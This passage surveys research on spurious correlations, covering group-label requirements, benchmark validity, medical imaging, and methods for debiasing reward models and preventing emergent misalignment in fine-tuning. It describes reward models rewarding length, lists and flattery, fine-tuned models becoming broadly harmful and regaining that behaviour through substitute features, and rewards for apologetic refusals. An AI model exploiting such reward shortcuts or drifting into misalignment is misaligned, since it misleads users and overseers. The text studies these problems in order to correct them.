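JTT, LfF and automatic feature reweighting (AFR) need group labels for validation data. Deep feature reweighting (DFR) needs them too, and also uses them to train its last layer. Group DRO and SCER need group labels for all the training data.

The uLA, NSF, CHORD and TCSL-CS papers report using no group labels in training or validation, and the CHORD paper lists ShortcutProbe and Evidential Alignment as using none either. Fazla and Hashemi also list EIIL and GEORGE as free of labels, but these older methods score 77.2% and 76.2% on Waterbirds, below class-balanced training.

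The summary tables in these papers are not a reliable guide to which methods need labels. In the NSF paper, Li and colleagues mark JTT as needing no validation labels, although the JTT paper showed how badly it does without them. The CHORD paper corrects this but marks uLA as using validation labels, which Tsirigotis and colleagues designed it to avoid.

A method can also benefit from group labels without using them directly. Liu and colleagues note that some methods assume a validation set balanced by group. NSF and CHORD don't take group labels as input, but they fit their corrections on the Waterbirds validation images, which were split evenly between backgrounds using those labels. A hospital with an unknown confounder couldn't do this, so its validation set would be as imbalanced as its training set. The Waterbirds scores don't show how well either method would work in that setting.

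Group labels can also influence the design of a method. A researcher who tests each new idea on Waterbirds and keeps the ones that raise the worst-group score is using the labels to choose a method, even if the finished method needs none.

### Benchmarks that disagree

Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) asked in *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks* whether different benchmarks favor the same methods. They used published scores for 22 methods, all with settings chosen by worst-group validation accuracy. Scores on Waterbirds were only mildly correlated with scores on CelebA, and negatively correlated with scores on NICO++, another image collection. DFR was the best method on Waterbirds and the second worst on NICO++.

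They proposed three criteria that a benchmark should meet:

1. Standard training should fail on it, with clearly different accuracy from group to group.
2. It should separate the methods, giving them different worst-group accuracies.
3. It should agree with other benchmarks that pose a similar problem, and agree less with those that don't.

The third criterion requires a way to tell which benchmarks are similar. Bell and colleagues train one model in the standard way and another with each example weighted inversely to the size of its group. They then compare how well the two models predict the true labels in the worst group of the test set:

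K = log [ P(labels | reweighted model) / P(labels | standard model) ]

If the reweighted model gives an image's correct label a probability of 0.8 and the standard model gives it 0.3, K for that image is log(0.8 / 0.3), or about 0.98. A high K means the spurious correlation is a large part of the task's difficulty, while a K near zero means the worst group is hard for some other reason.

| Benchmark | Spread between groups (points) | Spread between methods (points) | K | Drop in agreement per unit of K |
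|---|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 23.6 | 13.9 | 2.39 | 0.34 |
| Waterbirds | 12.7 | 5.3 | 1.32 | 0.41 |
| CivilComments | 19.4 | 8.1 | 1.00 | 0.30 |
| MultiNLI | 10.8 | 10.9 | −0.15 | −0.04 |
| ImageNetBG | 0.7 | 2.2 | −0.01 | 0.03 |

The spreads are standard deviations. The last column shows how much the correlation between two benchmarks' scores falls as their values of K move apart, so a valid benchmark should have a clearly positive number. ImageNetBG, a test of reliance on image backgrounds, fails all three criteria. MultiNLI fails only the third.

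The case against MultiNLI is weaker than it looks because Bell and colleagues compared it mostly with image benchmarks, and they note that values of K from image networks and text networks are not comparable. The negative correlation between Waterbirds and NICO++ is also less alarming given that NICO++ has a K of −0.47. Its worst groups seem to be hard for reasons that have little to do with a spurious correlation, so there is little reason to expect the same methods to do best on both benchmarks.

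A high K can reflect a rare class as well as a misleading attribute, because weighting by group size also balances the classes. CelebA has the highest K of any benchmark tested, and balancing its classes achieved almost as much as JTT did.

Bell and colleagues advise practitioners to compute K for their own data and use the method that did best on the valid benchmark with the closest K. In their tests, this choice was best or tied for best on five of eight datasets. It beat the usual practice of picking the method with the highest average score by at most about two points. On MetaShift, which pairs cats and dogs with indoor and outdoor scenes, it was almost four points worse than the usual practice. Computing K requires group labels, so the advice doesn't help with an unrecorded confounder.

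They also object to CelebA on ethical grounds, because it relies on a binary gender label that an outside annotator assigned from a photograph. They say researchers should stop using it as a benchmark.

### Medical images

CheXpert is a collection of more than 200,000 chest X-rays. Unlike Waterbirds, it was not built to have one obvious confounder. Li and colleagues trained models to classify the X-rays as showing illness or not, without naming a spurious attribute in advance, and scored the models on groups from an earlier benchmark.

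| Method | Average accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Standard training | 89.8% | 31.2% |
| JTT | 75.2% | 60.4% |
| NSF | 81.9% | 70.2% |
| CHORD | 81.6% | 71.4% |
| Group DRO, with group labels | 78.9% | 74.5% |

NSF and CHORD came within about four points of group DRO and had better average accuracy. But their overall error rate was about 18%, compared with about 10% for standard training. Whether that trade-off is worthwhile depends on how much each kind of mistake harms a patient, which neither accuracy figure measures.

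These results don't show that the methods removed a hidden confounder. For NSF, Li and colleagues produced heat maps of the image regions that influenced the model. In the examples they show, the standard model relied mainly on medical devices and the corrected one on clinically relevant areas. Reliance on devices could plausibly explain the bias, because devices are more common in X-rays of sick patients. But they did not score the models separately on patients with and without devices, so their results don't show that this change caused the improvement in worst-group accuracy.

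Class imbalance may again be part of the explanation. Among the 22 methods Bell and colleagues compared, a loss function developed for imbalanced classes did best on CheXpert, with a worst-group accuracy of 75.1%. This is higher than any score in the table, although its settings were chosen using group labels.

A second medical test was less favorable. *Bitrate-Constrained DRO* used Camelyon17, which tests whether a model can detect tumors in tissue slides from hospitals absent from its training data. Slides can vary in appearance between hospitals, as samples do between laboratory batches, but nobody defined groups for this task. Standard training was 70.6% accurate on the new hospitals, compared with 66.3% for JTT and 65.8% for LfF. Both drops are only about twice their margin of error. Group DRO, at 68.5%, didn't help either. JTT and LfF also did slightly worse than standard training on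 satellite images from later years than the training data.

That paper's own method came closest to standard training on both tasks, and one version slightly exceeded standard training on the tumor slides. In this method, a second network weights the training images using only simple features. It can give more weight to every bird on an unusual background, for example, but not to scattered images that share only a high loss. This restriction also protects the method from wrong labels. When the researchers assigned random wrong labels to some training images in Waterbirds and CelebA, the method did much better than JTT, which gave extra weight to the mislabeled images.

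### A known attribute as a test for an unknown one

A good score on Waterbirds shows that a method can reduce a network's reliance on the background without being given background labels. The background is large, easy to see and strongly correlated with the class label, which is why researchers chose it. A faint mark from one scanner may have none of these properties, so NSF and CHORD could both miss it.

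The recorded attribute may also differ from the one a particular model uses. Li and colleagues cite earlier work in which suppressing one shortcut made a model rely more on another. A worst-group score based on the first shortcut could still rise in that case, because it averages over all other attributes within each group.

One remedy is to score the same model on several attributes that played no part in its training. Li and colleagues did this with CREMA-D, a set of 7,442 recordings in which 91 actors express six emotions. They defined groups in five ways, and the model had to recognize the emotion:

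| Groups defined by emotion and | Standard training | CHORD |
|---|---|---|
| Sex | 62.0% | 66.7% |
| Race (two categories) | 61.5% | 69.6% |
| Age (two categories) | 62.5% | 69.4% |
| Age (four categories) | 52.6% | 64.5% |
| Sex and race together | 59.5% | 64.9% |

CHORD improved worst-group accuracy under all five definitions. Averaged across the five, it reached 67%, compared with between 55% and 61% for group DRO models that were each trained with the labels for one attribute. Li and colleagues trained each group DRO model only once and did not tune it, so the comparison probably understates what labels can do. They also caution that CHORD's result doesn't mean it found five separate biases. The result is still better evidence about an unknown attribute than another high score on Waterbirds, but all five definitions concern the speaker, so none of them would reveal a dependence on the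 microphone or the room.

Li and colleagues also swapped the roles of the two attributes in CelebA, making gender the target and hair color the spurious feature. CHORD raised worst-group accuracy from 87.2% to 96.0% with the same settings as before, so the method doesn't assume that one particular attribute is always the spurious one.

The standard benchmarks also contain at least a few examples of every combination of class and attribute. Tsirigotis and colleagues argue that this is unrealistic, because real images vary in so many ways that no dataset can cover all the combinations. They tested the effect of missing combinations with photographs of a robot arm holding colored objects. The model had to name each object's shape. During training, each shape appeared in only some of six colors, while the test images included all six colors equally often.

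| Colors per shape in training | Test images with a familiar combination | Standard training | JTT | uLA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33% | 31.9% | 31.9% | 59.6% |
| 3 | 50% | 47.7% | 48.9% | 80.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 71.9% | 67.8% | 91.1% |
| 5 | 83% | 83.1% | 83.3% | 98.1% |

Standard training and JTT scored close to the share of familiar combinations, as a model would if it recognized only those. Group DRO had the color labels but did no better, because reweighting can't increase the influence of images missing from the training set. uLA did much better, which Tsirigotis and colleagues attribute to the network's initial training without labels rather than to uLA's guesses about the hidden attribute. Accuracy rose considerably further when they replaced those guesses with the true colors.

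## Use on language models and reward models

A reward model is a network that predicts how much people would like a language model's answer to a question. It learns from pairs of answers to the same question and a record of which answer a person preferred. In the most common form, the reward model gives each answer a score, and training adjusts the scores so that

P(A preferred to B) = σ(score of A − score of B)

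fits the recorded choices. Here σ is the logistic function, which turns a difference of 0 into a probability of 50% and a difference of 2 into 88%. Developers use the scores to train language models or to pick the best of several answers. If the reward model wrongly favors some feature, a language model trained on its scores will produce more of it.

Length is the best-known example. Liu, Xiong and colleagues (2024), a different group from JTT's developers, point out in *RRM* that if 80% of the preferred answers are the longer ones, a reward model can be right 80% of the time just by picking the longer answer. In their own 700,000 pairs, the preferred answer was longer about 60% of the time.

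Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) found a similar pattern for formatting in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*. They examined 2,500 pairs of answers from a widely used training collection. When only one answer contained a list, people had chosen it 65.5% of the time. The researchers then rewrote answers so that two versions differed mainly in formatting, and the models they tested preferred the list in 89.5% of cases.

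A strong preference isn't necessarily a mistake, though. Human raters also liked the lists, and the reward models disagreed with the human majority on only about 15% of these pairs, compared with more than half for jargon and vague claims. Someone has to decide which preferences are unwanted, as with the bird and the background.

### Removing features by hand

Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, studied a case in which the wanted and unwanted features coincide completely. They trained a classifier to tell professors from nurses by their biographies, using data in which all the professors were men and all the nurses were women. Reweighting can't help here, because there are no female professors or male nurses to upweight. The researchers worry about the same problem in language models trained on human feedback, where "the overseer approves of this" and "this is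 desirable" may predict the training labels equally well.

Their method relies on a sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks down a language model's internal activity into a sum of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features respond to something a person can recognize, such as a topic or a type of word. The method, SHIFT, has four steps:

1. Train the classifier on the confounded data. Estimate how much its output would change if each feature were zero, and keep the features that matter most.
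2. Have a person look at ordinary text that activates each feature, and at the words the feature makes more likely, and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero.
4. If desired, train the classifier further on the same data.

The classifier, built on a small language model with 70 million parameters, depended mainly on 67 features. Marks and colleagues judged 55 of them irrelevant, including some that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women. They then tested the classifier on equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses:

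| Classifier | Matches profession | Matches gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before correction | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| SHIFT, steps 1 to 3 | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, all four steps | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 features removed using gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| 55 neurons removed using gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| Trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

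The predictions of a classifier that ignores gender should match gender 50% of the time. The first row implies that the original classifier was right about 99% of the time for male professors and female nurses, but only about 25% of the time for female professors and male nurses. After all four steps, SHIFT performed nearly as well as a classifier trained on balanced data. Using human judgment to choose which features to remove worked at least as well as using gender labels.

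SHIFT can remove a confounder that statistics alone can't because it uses information from outside the training set. The language model had already learned from general text, in which women and nursing often appear separately, so it could represent them with different features. A person could then decide from each feature's meaning whether it was relevant to the task. After the gender features were removed, further training on the confounded data was much safer, because the classifier could no longer easily use gender to fit the data. The same approach failed with individual neurons, almost none of which a person could interpret.

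Whoever supervises the training doesn't need to list the unwanted features in advance, but must know what the task requires and recognize what each feature represents. The experiment is a weak test of whether the method can find an unsuspected confounder, because Marks and colleagues created the confounding themselves and knew to look for gender.

A feature stays in the classifier if the overseer doesn't recognize it as unwanted. Step 4 could then make the classifier rely on it more, because it still predicts the training labels and other predictive features have been removed. An overseer who removes every unfamiliar feature risks overcorrecting. The autoencoders also failed to capture between 1% and 15% of the variance in the model's internal activity, and nobody can inspect a dependence in that remainder.

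### Blocking features during training

Concept ablation fine-tuning, introduced by Casademunt and colleagues in 2025, applies a similar idea during fine-tuning, which is further training of an existing language model on a narrower set of examples. *One Bias After Another* (Fein, Lamparth and colleagues, 2026) describes the method as nulling out directions found with sparse autoencoders to steer fine-tuning away from misaligned behavior. Nulling a direction means subtracting the part of the model's internal state that lies along it. If the state is (3, 4) and the unwanted concept lies along the first axis, the result is (0, 4). The model then has to fit the training examples without that concept.

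A model that learns to give bad advice on one subject can become misaligned and begin to give harmful answers on others. The training examples fit both "give bad financial advice" and "be harmful in general", just as the biographies could be sorted by either profession or gender.

In *BLOCK-EM*, Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026) tried to prevent this spread without specifying the concepts beforehand. They compared the original model with one that had already become harmful to find features whose activity had changed. They kept 20 that could make the original model harmful when strengthened and make the harmful model safer when reversed. During a new round of fine-tuning, they penalized the model whenever one of these features moved further in the harmful direction than in the original model.

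Without the penalty, 40% of answers to a separate set of general prompts were harmful. A moderate penalty reduced this to 21%. A very strong penalty reduced it to 2.8% but left 12% of answers incoherent. Freezing the layers after the penalized one avoided most of the incoherence and still reduced harmful answers from 38% to 3%. Features found using financial advice also worked for other subjects, such as legal advice and insecure code.

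The harmful behavior gradually returned when training continued for more epochs, even under a strong penalty. Further tests suggested that the model had learned other features that served the same purpose. Blocking these too kept the rate of the behavior lower, so a list of unwanted features that is adequate at one point in training may not be adequate later.

To use this method, the overseer must be able to recognize the harmful behavior and must already have a model that shows it, but doesn't need to understand the features. If the test prompts never trigger the behavior, comparing the two models cannot identify the features behind it.

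### How reliable the features are

Later tests cast doubt on the dictionaries that these methods use. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin and Dontsov, 2026) tested dictionaries on artificial data with known features. Three of four leading designs recovered only 7% to 9% of the features, though their reconstructions explained about 71% of the variance. On real language models, versions with partly random features scored almost as well as fully trained ones for interpretability (0.87 against 0.90) and for editing the model's behavior (0.73 against 0.72). A feature that makes sense to a person may therefore not be one the language model uses as a unit.

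*Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) examined an automated benchmark based on SHIFT. The benchmark removes the features most closely associated with an unwanted attribute and measures how much less biased a classifier becomes. When it removed 500 features, the score fell as the autoencoders received more training, which would mean that training made them worse. At the standard setting of ten features, the score still fell with more training for two of four autoencoders. On artificial data, scores from removing many features correlated negatively with the autoencoders' true quality. Chanin recommends against using the benchmark.

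These findings don't overturn the accuracies that Marks and colleagues measured on real biographies, where a person chose the features. But given these findings, a practitioner has no good way to tell in advance whether a new model's dictionary is good enough for SHIFT.

### Comparisons for a bias that someone has named

Because reward models learn from pairs of answers, researchers can also build pairs in which they know which answer should score higher, or that both should score the same.

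Bharadwaj and colleagues targeted five named biases in reward models: length, lists, jargon, flattery and vagueness. A language model rewrote an answer to exaggerate one of these, then rewrote the result to remove it, so that both versions carried traces of rewriting. The researchers added pairs of these versions to the training data, with the exaggerated version marked as worse. This reduced the reward models' average disagreement with human raters from 39.4% to 32.5%.

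Other methods change the reward model's internal activity, and many also need a named bias. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (Shinoda, Nishida and Nishida, 2026) suppresses neurons associated with predefined attributes, and *BiasReducer* (2026) adjusts a reward model's sensitivity to attributes such as length and confidence. Fein and colleagues remove a single direction for each bias. This worked for length, expressions of uncertainty and answer order, but not for flattery or a preference for the writing style of particular language models.

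Fein and colleagues also found overcorrection. They gave five reward models correct solutions to school math problems in a short and a long version, averaging 171 and 477 words, along with incorrect solutions averaging 184 words. An older model favored the long versions. Several newer models, whose developers had curated the training data to remove a preference for length, favored the short ones and could rank a short wrong answer above a long correct one.

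### Answers to other questions

Liu and colleagues' method, RRM, doesn't require anyone to name the bias. It borrows answers from unrelated questions. Take a question about boiling eggs, and add the preferred and rejected answers to two other questions, one about Peru and one about bicycle chains. There are now six answers, which form 15 pairs. The labels for the egg question follow three rules:

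1. If both answers are about eggs, keep the original preference.
2. If only one is about eggs, it wins, even if it is the answer that people rejected.
3. If neither is about eggs, the pair is a tie.

The first rule covers one pair, the second covers eight and the third covers six. In the eight pairs, the preferred and the rejected egg answer are each paired with two preferred and two rejected answers from elsewhere. The winning and losing sides are therefore both half preferred and half rejected answers, so across the whole collection length doesn't predict which side wins these pairs. If the longer answer wins 60% of the original pairs and 50% of these, it wins 51% of all pairs with a winner.

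The ties serve as negative controls. If the question is how to boil eggs, an answer about Peru and one about bicycle chains are equally useless, so any difference in their scores must come from something other than how well they answer the question. Liu and colleagues kept only the added pairs that an ordinary reward model judged poorly, which brought the training set to 2.4 million pairs.

Average accuracy on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models, rose from 80.6% to 84.2%. Accuracy rose from 51.5% to 65.6% on difficult conversations but fell from 94.6% to 90.6% on reasoning. Liu and colleagues suggest that irrelevant features affect math and coding less.

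They also trained a language model with each reward model and compared its answers with GPT-4's on a test that adjusts for length. The win rate was 33.5% with the ordinary reward model and 52.5% with RRM, and RRM's answers were about 30% shorter. But an earlier method that corrects only for length reached 48.3%, which is more than three-quarters of the same improvement. Dropping the ties made little difference, so most of the benefit came from the pairs with one relevant answer. *Adversarial Training of Reward Models* (2025), by another group, also found the approach effective.

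In a separate experiment, Liu and colleagues tested a feature that the method had no information about. They added the phrase "Sure, here is the response:" to 10% of the preferred answers in training, then had each reward model choose the best of 8 or 64 new answers, some of which began with the phrase. RRM chose an answer with the phrase less often than the ordinary reward model did.

The overseer only has to know which answers belong to which question, but that knowledge can't rule out a preference for length. A reward model could satisfy all three rules by checking relevance first and then choosing the longer answer whenever both are relevant. Training would still reward that strategy on the original pairs, and the added pairs wouldn't contradict it. RRM therefore works only to the extent that learning to ignore length when comparing irrelevant answers also makes a network ignore it when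 comparing relevant ones.

The borrowed answers also can't reveal a bias that depends on the question. An answer that flatters a user by agreeing with their opinion no longer does so when paired with an unrelated question, and a wrong answer that sounded convincing as a reply to the original question no longer sounds convincing. There is also a risk of overcorrection. If good writing makes an answer better whatever the question, labeling a well-written and a badly written answer as a tie may teach the reward model to undervalue good writing.

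### Naming what should matter

Srivastava, Singh and colleagues (2025), in *Robust Reward Modeling via Causal Rubrics*, reverse the usual task. Instead of listing what a reward model should ignore, they list what it should use. Their method, Crome, has four steps:

1. Ask a language model which attributes make an answer good, such as factual accuracy or relevance.
2. Have it rewrite answers to improve or worsen one attribute at a time, and label the better version as the winner.
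3. Pair the original and rewritten answers with an unrelated question, and label them as ties.
4. Keep the new pairs that an ordinary reward model gets wrong or is unsure about, and train on these together with the original pairs.

For a tie, the loss is

−½ [log σ(Δ) + log σ(−Δ)]

where Δ is the difference between the two scores. The loss is lowest, at 0.69, when the scores are equal, and rises to 1.13 when they differ by 2.

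Step 3 deals with side effects of the rewriting. For example, making an answer clearer may also make it longer, so the pairs from step 2 could teach the reward model to favor length. To discourage this, step 3 puts both versions under an unrelated question and trains the reward model to score them equally.

Srivastava and colleagues trained all three kinds of reward model on the same original data and tested them on RewardBench:

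| Method | Average | Difficult conversations | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reward model | 81.2% | 63.6% | 77.5% | 85.9% |
| RRM | 82.5% | 71.1% | 74.7% | 87.3% |
| Crome | 87.8% | 72.3% | 87.1% | 94.4% |

Crome's advantage over RRM was smaller with another base model, averaging 1.1 points. A second test is more relevant to unnamed biases. It changes the wording of answers without changing their meaning, for example by paraphrasing them or adding irrelevant code. Crome did better on 21 of 23 kinds of change, although its training had not targeted any of them.

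Srivastava and colleagues also prove, for an idealized model, that training on such rewrites can recover what determines quality even when there are many unknown spurious attributes. The proof assumes that each rewrite changes exactly one wanted attribute and that wanted attributes don't influence spurious ones. The second assumption fails if, for example, a response's clarity affects its length. Ng, Blöbaum and colleagues (2025) prove in *Debiasing Reward Models by Representation Learning with Guarantees* that, under their model of how text arises, the wanted factors can be identified from the data even without a stand-in for the spurious ones.

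Crome uses a language model as its overseer and relies on it to identify what makes an answer good. If that model treats a confident tone as a sign of quality, step 2 will strengthen the bias. If it can't distinguish a correct proof from a subtly flawed one, it can't produce reliable pairs that differ in correctness, and the reward model may continue to judge proofs by their appearance. Crome still averaged 85.2% with a weaker language model, above RRM, but RewardBench doesn't show how well the method works on questions that neither language model can judge.

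### Searching for spurious patterns automatically

Ravuru and Srivastava (2026), in *UNMASK*, automate the search for unwanted features in text:

1. Show a language model 5,000 training examples without their labels. Ask it for surface patterns that recur but aren't logically necessary for the task, each with a line of code that checks whether a text contains the pattern.
2. Test the code, repair it if necessary, and merge patterns that duplicate each other.
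3. Keep the patterns that are associated with a label in one part of the data and again in another.
4. Check whether the trained classifier uses each pattern. A language model edits examples to remove the pattern without changing the correct label, and the researchers measure how far the classifier's prediction shifts.
5. Use the code to sort the training data into groups, then apply a method that normally needs group labels, such as DFR.

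Step 4 distinguishes patterns in the data from patterns the model has learned. In MultiNLI, the collection of sentence pairs, UNMASK found ten patterns, including the already known patterns of negation and overlapping words. BERT, a language model often used for classification, relied on nine, and a successor, RoBERTa, relied on six. The odds of one pattern's associated label were ten times as high when the pattern was present (an odds ratio of 10), yet neither model used that pattern.

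On CivilComments, patterns from UNMASK raised BERT's worst-group accuracy from 59.0% to 71.8%, compared with 70.1% for DFR with hand-labeled groups in earlier work. The patterns covered six of the eight demographic groups but missed "male" and "female". Skipping the check in step 4 lowered accuracy by only 1.2 points, less than the variation between runs. The best correction differed between tasks. DFR did best here but brought no improvement on sentence pairs.

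Ravuru and Srivastava then applied the first three steps to RewardBench2, a collection of preference data for testing reward models. They searched each of its six parts separately:

| Part | Pattern associated with preferred or rejected answers |
|---|---|
| Focus | Length and formatting, mostly in rejected answers |
| Safety | Apologetic refusals, with an odds ratio of 161 |
| Ties | Length, with an odds ratio of 2 |
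| Math | An opening in the style of a teacher |
| Factuality | Section headings |
| Precise instructions | None of 95 candidates |

This case study had no reward model to test, so it shows shortcuts that a reward model could use but not whether any model uses them. It also can't establish which patterns are spurious. The overseer may not have to think of the patterns, but somebody still has to judge whether each one should affect the reward. For example, people may want a refusal when a user asks for help with a crime, and a correction that treated refusals as irrelevant could make the reward model less safe.

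*RewardExplainer* (2026) instead starts from a particular reward model. The method used the model's scores on 50 pairs of answers to produce six candidate biases, including preferences for redundant elaboration and prestigious-sounding language. Fine-tuning on data built from such candidates improved three reward models on two tests of bias and largely preserved their general accuracy.

Both methods depend on a language model to propose the bias, and UNMASK also requires the bias to be a pattern that code can detect. Ravuru and Srivastava acknowledge that this excludes topic, style and anything else that depends on the meaning of a text. When they searched the precise-instructions data and found no shortcuts, they couldn't tell whether there were none or whether their code couldn't express them. A mistaken argument that persuades most raters would be a shortcut their code couldn't express,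 because no list of words or formatting marks separates it from a sound argument.
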